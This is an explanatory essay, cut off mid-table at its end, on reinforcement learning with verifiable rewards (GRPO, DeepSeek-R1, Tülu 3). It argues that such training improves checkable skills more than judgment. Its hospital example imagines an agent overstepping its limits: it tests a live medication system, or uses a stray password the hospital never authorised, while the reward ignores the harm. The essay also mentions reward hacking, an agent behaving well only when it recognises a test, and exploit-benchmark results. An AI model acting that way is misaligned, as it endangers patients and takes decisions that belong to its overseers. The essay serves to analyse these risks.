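# Why Reinforcement Learning on Verifiable Rewards Favors Narrow Skills over Judgment

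## How verifiable-reward training works and what is claimed about it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models by trial and error. A model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method suits tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass a set of tests. Since late 2024, it has produced much of the improvement in "reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

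One worry about verifiable-reward training is that if it mostly improves skills a program can check, models might become much better at getting things done without becoming correspondingly better at foreseeing and weighing the results. A program can check within seconds whether code works, but not whether running it was a good idea, because that depends on what happens afterwards and to whom. Whether models develop this way depends a good deal on how the training works.

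### From pretraining to a reasoning model

Developers build a reasoning model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for instance, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. This stage produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but can only continue a text plausibly. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions instead of answering.

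To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. Traditionally, they then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI described the standard version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People compared the model's answers and marked the ones they preferred. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those preferences as a score. The language model then generated answers for the reward model to score, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model toward answers that scored well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model saves labour, since having people rate every answer during training would be too expensive. People preferred the answers of a model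 trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback no longer always relies on humans to compare answers. For example, DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model for DeepSeek-R1 on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared.

RLVR keeps this arrangement but replaces the reward model with a verifier, meaning the program, answer key or test that decides whether an attempt earns the reward. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its name and used simple verifiers on about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, from grade-school word problems to competition questions, and for these a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the correct one. The other half were instructions with constraints that a short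 script can test. DeepSeek added code, with a compiler and a set of test cases as the verifier. It also gave a separate reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

Developers like verifiers because they cost little to run and are hard to game. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, but that it is hard to game only if the check really matches the goal. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them fail through reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Lambert and colleagues tried adding the reward model's score to the verifier's and got noisier, worse results than with the verifier alone. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar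 reason for choosing RLVR over RLHF. Every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so the developers did not need a reward model whose noise might obscure the signal.

DeepSeek's recipe shows how the stages fit together. The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RLVR directly to the base model. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in four steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, also summarizes these steps. The table shows how two scores changed during the process. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition. AlpacaEval gives the model open-ended requests and measures how often a judge prefers its answers.

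| Model or step | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR directly on the base model | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1, step 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1, step 2 | RLVR, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, step 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, both reasoning and general | 78.1 | 62.1 |
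| R1, step 4 | Reinforcement learning with verifiers for reasoning and reward models for general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 |

In step 2 the mathematics score rose by 15 points and the preference score by less than 6. In step 4 the pattern reversed. DeepSeek takes this to mean that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning greatly improves reasoning but has limited influence on how much users prefer the model's answers. That seems fair for this one model, but the prompts and the rewards changed together from step to step, so the table can't separate their effects. DeepSeek also used the preference reward in only the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps of the final stage, because it found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

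Other developers order the stages differently. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR last, after tuning their model on preferences. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Where and What to Reward?* that production recipes often combine the two kinds of reward.

### The objective and one training step

Written out, the goal of RLVR is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

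Here *x* is a task and *y* is a rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task by the model π_θ. The verifier's reward is *v*(*x*, *y*), which Lambert and colleagues set to 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The first term is the model's average expected reward. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. RLHF uses the same formula with a reward model's score in place of *v*.

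The penalty is there because a model trained on one reward tends to get worse at other things. As Lambert and colleagues lowered β, their models drifted further from the reference model, and the models' average score across a wide set of benchmarks usually fell. DeepSeek used a weak penalty for R1-Zero, setting β to 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which both train models to solve mathematics problems with tools, drop the penalty altogether.

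The formula says what to maximize and leaves open how. The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor PPO needs an additional model, typically about as large as the one in training, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point of an answer. GRPO does away with that model and compares the attempts with one another. (The choice of algorithm and the choice of reward are separate matters. DeepSeekMath used GRPO with a learned reward model, and Tülu 3 used PPO with verifiers.)

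One step of GRPO with a verifier goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes a group of rollouts, say eight. The sampling is random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less so.

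Suppose that two of the eight rollouts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are therefore

$$A_{\text{pass}}=\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx +1.73,\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx -0.58$$

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, as with two passes at +1.73 and six failures at −0.58. The algorithm scores each attempt only against the others in its group, not by how well the group did overall. Because it divides by the standard deviation, the size of the reward doesn't matter either. If a pass earned 10, as in Tülu 3, instead of 1, the advantages would be exactly the same.

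The division has another effect, which is to make rare results count for more. If only one rollout in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven pass, the lone failure gets −2.65. A simpler version, which *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives when it explains the core idea, stops after subtracting the mean, and on that version the two passes in the first example would get +0.75 and the six failures −0.25. (Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a model overconfident where the outcome is partly a matter of chance, as in forecasting.)

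Now suppose that all eight attempts fail. The mean and standard deviation are both 0, so every reward minus the mean is also 0. The formula in *AgentMath* includes a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight pass. GRPO can only learn from tasks that the model gets right some of the time, which is why pretraining matters so much to the later stages. DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's success to a base model that had already seen a great deal of mathematics and code and could produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

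Step 4 needs two qualifications. The first is that GRPO limits how far a single update can go. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio leaves a set range. Yin and colleagues use PPO, which has the same kind of limit, and allow a change of 20 percent. DeepSeek set a far looser limit for R1 after finding that tight limits discarded the training signal from many tokens.

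The other is that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If an attempt makes a blunder halfway through, recovers and reaches the right answer, the blunder gets the same +1.73 as everything else. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this as a lack of information, since the reward indicates whether an attempt succeeded but not where it went wrong. However, a blunder turns up more often in failures than in successes, so over enough attempts the pushes against it should outweigh the pushes in its favour.

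Verifiable-reward training takes a large number of attempts. DeepSeek drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step of R1-Zero's training and ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million complete attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than older methods did, because an attempt's advantage is meaningful only relative to the rest of its group. Even a modest project uses its verifier heavily. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can check mathematically that a program meets its specification. The run used eight rollouts per prompt and called the Dafny verifier about 200,000 times. The average reward on held-out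 problems peaked at 0.581, then fell late in the run while the model kept improving on its training problems.

### From o1 to 2026

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought. It solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt at each, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o, and its performance kept rising with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not disclose what the training rewarded. In November 2024 Lambert and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, published the full recipe for Tülu 3 and named the method RLVR. They did not claim that the idea was wholly new, since others had already trained models on answer matching in mathematics. Their gains were modest. The smallest Tülu model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school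 word problems, and its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 reported a much larger gain, with R1-Zero rising from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME without any human examples of reasoning. By the end of that year Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review that Willison (2025) quotes. In 2026 Yin and colleagues describe the method as widely used to improve reasoning, and new models such as Mellum 2 finish their training with it. These accounts of its popularity are impressions from people in the field rather than a count, and the leading companies publish little about their recipes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift beginning in research, from exact verifiers toward language models that act as judges in fields where no exact answer exists.

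### The argument about judgment

The worry about judgment turns on two words. A skill, here, is the ability to produce a result that meets a stated specification. Judgment is the ability to decide whether and how to act, given the likely consequences, the uncertainty, the limits of one's authority and what matters. Foresight, the ability to predict what will follow from an action or event, is part of judgment. In full, the argument runs:

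1. RLVR improves the abilities that a program can check quickly and often.
2. A program can check many dangerous skills in this way, and mostly cannot check judgment.
3. Gains on checkable tasks carry over too weakly to judgment.
4. No substitute reward makes up the difference.

Therefore, as developers do more of this training, the gap will widen between what models can do and how well they foresee and weigh the consequences.

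The premise about quick and frequent checks follows more or less directly from the algorithm. GRPO needs a group of attempts at the same task and a verdict on each one, millions of times, so the checks need to be quick. DeepSeek had tests for software engineering tasks, but they took so long to run that the company did little large-scale reinforcement learning on those tasks, and it reported that R1 was not a huge improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on them. Jason Wei's "verifier's law" generalizes this idea by tying how easily an AI can learn a task to how easily someone can check it.

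The second premise sorts particular abilities by whether a program can check them. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. A script can tell whether an exploit worked in a test environment, and the developer can reset the machine and let the model try again. But suppose a model with access to a company's systems discovers that it could finish a job sooner by switching off the backups. If it does so, a test of whether the job got done will pass. Whether switching off the backups was acceptable depends on what fails next month, how much the company would lose, and whether anyone had given the model permission, and no test suite contains those answers. *What Broke & Why* makes a related concession that programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness. The argument still has to defend extending that claim from helpfulness to judgment.

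The argument about weak carry-over requires only that judgment improve more slowly than skill. Practice on mathematics and code may still help judgment, because a model that has learned to check its own work and consider alternatives might use those habits when it thinks about consequences. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, trained on reasoning tasks alone, performed poorly at writing and at answering general questions. This illustrates the kind of unevenness people have in mind, though writing is not the same as judgment.

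Developers can choose from many substitute rewards. They can use reward models, or rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge (usually another model) uses to score a response. They can also score forecasts against what later happened, or simulate the consequences of an action. The fourth premise is that none of these, alone or together, provides as reliable a reward for judgment as a test suite does for code. DeepSeek took a similar position in 2025. It predicted that machines would surpass people at any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate, but said it was still an open challenge to scale pure reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward.

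The argument concludes that the gap between skill and judgment will widen, which could happen even while judgment improved, as long as skill improved faster. A finding that newer models show more judgment than older ones would therefore not by itself refute the argument. Some of the premises are also likely to last longer than others. GRPO learns only from attempts it can score, which is a property of the algorithm. How far gains carry over to judgment, and how good the substitute rewards for judgment are, depend on particular models and techniques, so a better training environment or a better judge could change them. Either strong carry-over or a good enough substitute reward would alone defeat the argument, even if no one ever found a way to score judgment directly.

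## What counts as skill and what counts as judgment

A skill has to meet a specification, which is a description of success that someone fixes before the work starts. "Make these twelve tests pass" is a specification. So is "translate this letter into Polish that a native speaker would find natural", although no program can check that reliably. Skill therefore covers more than a verifier can score. If "skill" meant whatever a program can check, verifiers would train skill rather than judgment by definition, and no experiment could test that claim.

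Judgment covers what the specification leaves open, such as whether to do the task at all, by what means and at whose risk. The distinction dates back to Aristotle, who separated making from acting in *The Nicomachean Ethics* and held that skill belongs to making. Acting well takes practical wisdom, by which he meant deliberating well about what is good for oneself as a whole, not just in one respect such as health. A surgeon may know exactly how to replace a hip, but deciding whether a frail patient of ninety should have the operation takes judgment. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026), which compares language models with professional planners, bases its framework on Aristotle's division.

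In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. They define wisdom as a set of abilities for handling intractable problems, meaning those that resist analytic methods such as optimization. A problem can be intractable because the values at stake have no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because the situation lies far outside anyone's experience. They consider much of wisdom to be metacognition, the monitoring and management of one's own thinking. One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. This illustrates metacognition, since Daphne's expertise only helps the patient if she notices its limits, although "intractable" seems a strong word for a problem she can solve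 by asking.

### A flaw in a hospital's software

For example, a hospital might ask an AI agent to confirm a reported flaw in the software that stores its medication orders. According to the report, a malformed message lets an outsider read the database. The agent can send the message to a copy of the system on a test machine, which takes an hour to set up, or to the live system, which is available immediately. A script then checks whether the agent has retrieved a test record from the database.

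The script returns a pass either way, so RLVR with this script as the verifier would give both attempts a reward of 1. The two routes also take nearly the same skill, because the message is the same. If the training also favoured short attempts, it would favour using the live system. But the message might crash the live server while nurses are using it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a framework for governing AI systems, proposes asking whether an action affects anyone besides the person requesting it and whether anyone can undo it. Here the action could affect patients, and nobody can undo a missed dose.

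A sensible agent would normally use the copy. Judgment has five parts: predicting consequences, knowing how sure one is, recognizing the limits of one's authority, weighing different kinds of outcomes, and deciding whether the specification was right. Small changes to the case can make any one of these fail while the others hold.

Suppose the hospital has allowed tests on the live system, and about one test in 500 brings a server down. The agent puts the risk at one in 500 and goes ahead, and the server crashes. The server's manual describes this crash, but the agent had read the manual without making the connection. It had permission, and its estimate was reasonable for live tests in general, but it failed to predict what would happen to this particular server.

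Now suppose that the manual contains no such warning, but the agent has never used this version of the software. It correctly predicts that the server will most likely survive, but it puts the chance of a crash at one in 1,000 when systems this unfamiliar crash one time in ten. If a crash would lose the hospital 100 hours of staff work, the expected loss from the live test is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 hours on the agent's estimate and 100 × 0.1 = 10 hours on the correct one. Building the copy takes one hour. The agent's overconfidence therefore leads it to choose the live test over the copy, and that overconfidence is a mistake even in the nine cases out of ten when the server stays up.

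In another version, the live test is safe and the agent is right to be sure of it, but the hospital agreed only to tests on a copy. The agent has a password for the live system because somebody left one in a configuration file. It runs the test and nothing breaks, but it has still made a decision that belonged to the hospital.

Authority can also mean the standing to give advice. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) discuss a program that tells a rejected loan applicant which changes, such as a higher income, would have led to approval. The advice may be correct about the lender's model but useless to an applicant who cannot earn more, so the program has to determine whether to present the advice, qualify it or withhold it. Ji and his co-authors want benchmarks to test whether a system can manage its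 abilities in this way, as well as whether it has those abilities.

The calculation about the crash measured all harm in hours of staff work, which can itself lead to a bad decision. An agent might have permission to run the live test and estimate the odds of a crash correctly, but still underestimate the harm by counting an interrupted dose as ten minutes of a nurse's time. Careful people can find it hard to compare such harms too. If the copy took two days to build instead of an hour, thousands of patients' records would stay open to thieves for two more days, and someone would have to weigh that against a small risk to the treatment of a few.

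Finally, the agent can carry out a task perfectly when it should have done something else. Suppose the software's maker has already published a fix, and the hospital is waiting to install it until the flaw is confirmed. The agent spends two days building a faithful copy of the system and confirms the flaw there. It would have done better to point out that the version number already showed the system was vulnerable, so the hospital could install the fix at once. Johnson and colleagues treat setting goals as a typical intractable problem and note that people leave many of their assumptions unspoken.

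### Whether there is a right answer

The five parts differ a good deal in whether anyone could ever mark an agent's answer right or wrong.

| Part of judgment | Does a correct answer exist? | When does it become known? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting consequences | Yes | Seconds to years later, and usually only for the action the agent took |
| Knowing how sure one is | Yes, but only across many predictions | Once enough of the outcomes are in |
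| Recognizing the limits of authority | Usually, if a rule, a contract or a responsible person settles it | Often at once, by looking it up or asking |
| Weighing outcomes that differ in kind | In lopsided cases; otherwise people disagree | Perhaps never |
| Deciding whether the specification was right | Often, at least in part | After someone has used the result, if they realize what they needed |

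Questions of authority count against the claim that programs mostly cannot check judgment. The hospital could list the machines the agent is permitted to use, and a program could check within seconds whether the agent had accessed any others. The list would fail only where its author overlooked something, such as the fact that the "copy" still sends its orders to the real pharmacy.

Confidence can also be right or wrong, but a single outcome can't show which. If the agent puts the chance of a crash at one in ten and the server crashes, the estimate may still have been right. Over several hundred such estimates, however, the stated chances can be compared with how often crashes occurred. The agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency is called calibration, and researchers have tested it extensively in language models.

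Johnson and colleagues draw a similar line between two kinds of metacognition. One kind, such as checking one's memory or reasoning, improves performance on tasks with clear criteria of accuracy. The other, which they call perspectival metacognition, coordinates viewpoints that may all have merit, and they consider it the weak link in current AI. Their evidence for this claim is weak. They cite models inventing answers instead of admitting ignorance and misjudging their own goals, their abilities and the strength of their evidence. Most of these are failures to know one's own limits, and they show little about how well models balance one person's interests against another's.

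Predictions eventually come true or don't, but an agent that has to act sees only the result of the action it chose. For example, if it sends a message to a copy of a server, nobody learns what the message would have done to the live server. Forecasts of public events largely avoid this problem, because the event usually turns out the same way whatever the forecaster said.

Weighing is the least tractable part of judgment. Ruthenis complains in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* that wisdom lacks definitions precise enough for an evaluator to tell whether an attempt at it succeeded. That is true of the hard cases, but it's easy to overestimate how many there are. Hardly anyone would defend putting patients' medication at risk to save an hour's work. Serious disagreement starts when both options have serious drawbacks, and an agent could avoid a lot of harm just by getting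 the cases right where one option is clearly worse.

Even when an outcome is known, it can mislead an evaluator about the judgment behind it. The agent that used the stray password caused no damage, so an evaluator who looked only at the result would have approved. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a test of wisdom has to examine the reasoning as well as the result. They add that typical training scores only a model's outputs, so a model might learn to produce the decisions a wise person would make without reasoning like one.

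### Not foreseeing harm and not caring about it

Imagine that two agents each send the message to a live server and crash it. The first is ignorant of the harm because it predicted that the server would survive. The second predicted the crash but was indifferent to it, because a crash didn't affect whether it passed. Better foresight would have stopped the ignorant agent, but not the indifferent one, which might even use it to choose harms that nobody would notice.

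An agent is indifferent in this sense if predicting harm has no effect on what it does. This doesn't require malice or feelings of any kind. Johnson and colleagues divide harmful AI failures into incompetence and malevolence, but the indifferent agent doesn't fit either category well, since it is competent and has no wish to hurt anyone. It is better described using Aristotle's distinction between virtue, which makes people aim at the right goal, and practical wisdom, which makes them choose the right means. The indifferent agent is good at finding means, but its goal includes nothing about the patients.

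One way to tell the two apart is to inform both agents in advance that the message will crash the server. The ignorant agent should switch to the copy, while the indifferent one will carry on as before. (The test is not foolproof, because an agent that recognizes it as a test may behave well for the occasion.)

Both kinds of agent lack judgment. The ignorant agent fails to predict the outcome or to notice how uncertain its prediction is, while the indifferent agent gives the outcome no weight. A reward that depends only on confirming the flaw corrects neither failure, so evidence that a model predicts consequences well would answer only half of the worry about verifiable-reward training. The model might still give those consequences no weight.

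Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful that wise metacognition and concern for others go together. They report that people with wise metacognition tend to be more oriented toward the common good, and suggest that wise AI might be too. This is weak support, because most people already have some concern for others that wise reasoning can draw on, and a machine may have none. They also note that most models of human wisdom treat concern for others as a central component alongside metacognition.

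### Whether judgment is just more skill

Some philosophers would reject the division between skill and judgment. Swartwood (2013), in *Wisdom as an expert skill*, argues that wisdom is primarily the same kind of achievement as expert decision-making in fields such as firefighting. Tsai, in *Wisdom*, likewise presents wisdom as knowing how to live well and explains it in terms of the features of skill. If they are right, judgment may just be skill at harder tasks.

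Critics reply that wisdom and expertise differ in important ways, including motivation. A person's motives affect how virtuous others judge them to be, but apparently not how skilled. Stichter answers in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills* that people can also judge skilled performers by how committed they are to the ends of the skill. On that view, a security tester who doesn't care whether the hospital stays safe is a worse security tester.

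The objection applies easily to machines. The hospital could rewrite its request as "confirm the flaw, on an approved machine, without interrupting anyone's care". The careful agent would then meet the specification and the careless one would not, so what looked like judgment would become skill at meeting a longer specification. Someone could revise the request this way for any lapse of judgment, moving the line between skill and judgment each time.

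This seems right, and there may well be no principled line between skill and judgment. But the argument about verifiable rewards requires only a difference in the feedback available for training. Adding "without interrupting anyone's care" to the request does not produce a program that can tell whether the agent complied. A script can confirm that the server stayed up during the test, but it can't easily confirm that no patient came to harm over the following week, or that any harm was due to the test. The comparison with firefighting supports the same point. A fire crew can often see within minutes whether a decision worked, and it fights many fires over a career. If wisdom is a skill of that sort, an agent presumably needs similar practice to acquire it, and someone has to provide many situations in which it can see whether its decisions worked.

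The argument about training claims only that judgment will lag wherever usable feedback is scarce. It doesn't require the stronger view that machines can't acquire judgment at all. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* suggests that practical wisdom may depend on having a place in a network of institutions, which AI systems lack, in which case no amount of feedback would be enough.

Greater scale, another proposed solution, would not fix the problem in the hospital case. More computing would let the agent attempt the task more often, but every successful attempt on the live system would still earn the same reward as one on the copy. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of metacognitive AI, considers the related objection that ever cheaper computing will make it pointless to manage limited resources cleverly, and answers that metacognition does more than save resources.

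## Which tasks give feedback that can be trained on

The AI researcher Jason Wei published his verifier's law in July 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His starting point is that checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. A hard sudoku might take an hour to solve but a minute to check.

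Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Graded reward: the check can rank several solutions to one problem, not just pass or fail them.

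Graded reward is the easiest to do without, since GRPO can learn from passes and failures alone. It helps most when a task is so hard that every attempt fails. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail, but two complete three of the task's five stages while the other six complete only one. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the model would learn nothing from this group. A verifier that rewards each completed stage gives the two better attempts an advantage of +1.73, the same as if only those two had passed.

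Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But as Wei points out, researchers rarely adopt a benchmark they can't score, so this record includes few hard-to-verify tasks. It is therefore stronger evidence that AI can master checkable tasks than that it learns other tasks more slowly. Wei's description of the relationship as "proportional" is also imprecise, since nobody has a unit of verifiability. His "law" is a rule of thumb with a plausible mechanism, because quick, reliable checks allow many updates to the model, each with a clear signal.

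People can also make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and thorough test cases let someone check code without reading it. This doesn't work for every task. One of Wei's examples is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test on a population. He expects AI to have a "jagged edge", meaning it will be much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. People who worry about judgment expect something similar, but Wei finds the prospect exciting.

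### Whether the model can practise

Andrej Karpathy gave a shorter list in a November 2025 post, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025). He asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. The environment must be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each attempt.

The main addition to Wei's properties is the ability to reset a task, since those properties mostly describe the check. A task can have an excellent check and still be nearly impossible to practise. For example, everyone can see within minutes whether a rocket has reached orbit, but each attempt uses up a rocket. GRPO's comparisons also work best if every attempt in a group starts from the same state.

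Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that a task needs to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves identically every time. Coding fits well because a developer can copy a software project a thousand times, remove the same feature from each copy and have a thousand agents try to restore it.

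Patel's main example of a task that is verifiable but hard to practise at scale is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications as a person would. Developers can easily check whether the model has ordered the right item or submitted a tax return, yet Patel observes that models have improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding or mathematics. A thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular sites instead, but this takes a lot of labour.

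The example is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grindability. Patel acknowledges other likely causes, such as the smaller amount of high-quality visual material in pretraining and how quickly video fills the space models have for input. He also gives no measurements of how slow progress has been. He expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build faithful imitations of websites themselves. If these imitations became easy to produce and progress stayed slow, grindability would look less important.

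For some tasks, nobody can build a good enough simulation. Patel's examples include building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. Each attempt happens in the real world, the result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see whether that speech mattered.

These tasks are hard to train on partly because current models learn so little from each attempt, whereas a person may learn a good deal from losing one election. The need for grindable tasks therefore comes partly from present training methods, and a method that needed fewer attempts would reduce it. Patel discusses one candidate, on-policy self-distillation. After a long working session, it trains the model to make the same predictions without the session's record as it would make with it. This doesn't require a verifier to score the session, but it can only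 preserve what the model worked out during the session, so it depends on the model having drawn the right lessons.

### Five activities compared

The table rates five activities on Wei's properties and on whether a developer can reset them. The ratings are rough and describe typical cases.

| Activity | Agreed answer | Fast check | Many checks at once | Low noise | Graded reward | Resettable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
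| Ordinary coding | Mostly | Usually | Yes | With good tests | Yes | Yes |
| Exploit writing | Yes | Usually | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Computational design of molecules or parts | Yes, for the simulated property | Varies | Yes | If the simulation is accurate | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting an action's side effects | Yes, once they are known | Sometimes | In a test environment | Rarely | Partly | In a test environment |
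| Advising on a long-term policy | Often not | No | No | No | Rarely | No |

Coding does well on every count, except that large software projects can have slow tests.

In computational design, the quality of the feedback depends heavily on what the program measures. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, tests them and builds on the best. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A program can measure any proposed answer to that problem exactly, so the feedback has almost no noise. For a new drug molecule, the program may only be able to calculate how strongly the molecule should bind to its target. If the calculation contains an error, the search may find a molecule that scores well because of the error and does nothing in a test tube.

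Only some of the side effects of an agent's actions give feedback that can be trained on. If an agent runs a command on a test machine, a script can compare the files before and after and report anything the command changed by accident. A developer could use these reports to train a model to predict such changes. The script can't detect effects beyond the machine, such as problems for a colleague who relied on a file the agent moved.

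Policy advice has nearly all of these problems. Suppose a model advises a city to charge drivers for entering the centre. Traffic and shop revenues would take years to settle, and a recession could change both in the meantime. There is only one city to try the charge on. Even with perfect data, residents might disagree about whether quieter streets were worth the cost to people who have to drive.

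### Whether the dangerous skills are the checkable ones

The argument about judgment depends on many dangerous skills being checkable. The table partly supports this, because exploit writing gets ratings as good as ordinary coding. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside researchers and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, test this skill. One benchmark, ExploitBench, divides the work into 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one without a human or model judge. The benchmark is used for measurement rather than training, but the same kind of check could also supply a reward, including partial credit for incomplete attempts.

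Even these checks have some noise. Another benchmark, ExploitGym, requires a model to use a particular flaw to reach a secret string. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview retrieved the string in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. In the other 69, or about 31%, it got in another way. A program could verify that the model had broken in, but the benchmark used a second model to judge whether it had used the right flaw. Those 69 results count as noise only if the developer wants to teach the model to exploit a particular flaw, rather than to break in by any route.

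Finding software flaws is harder to score than exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months). Epoch found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that left the best models much room to improve. It found that reported flaws had surged at companies using the model, but those companies had also started spending much more on finding flaws. Epoch concluded that the model was very capable at finding flaws but that its improvement over earlier models was unclear.

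One difficulty with bug detection is false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that models similar to Mythos Preview that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in patched code, so skilled people still have to sort through the reports. A working exploit removes much of this uncertainty by showing that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why some users saw few false alarms from Mythos Preview. A model that is good at a skill that can be checked, such as writing exploits, can therefore produce better feedback on a related skill that was harder to check, such as finding bugs.

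Laboratory biology is a clearer exception to the premise. It can be as dangerous as hacking, but cells take time to grow and no developer can copy a laboratory a thousand times. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, and the trial illustrates this slow pace.

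The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Hong and his co-authors randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model a way of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. The models were the best available in mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

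| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
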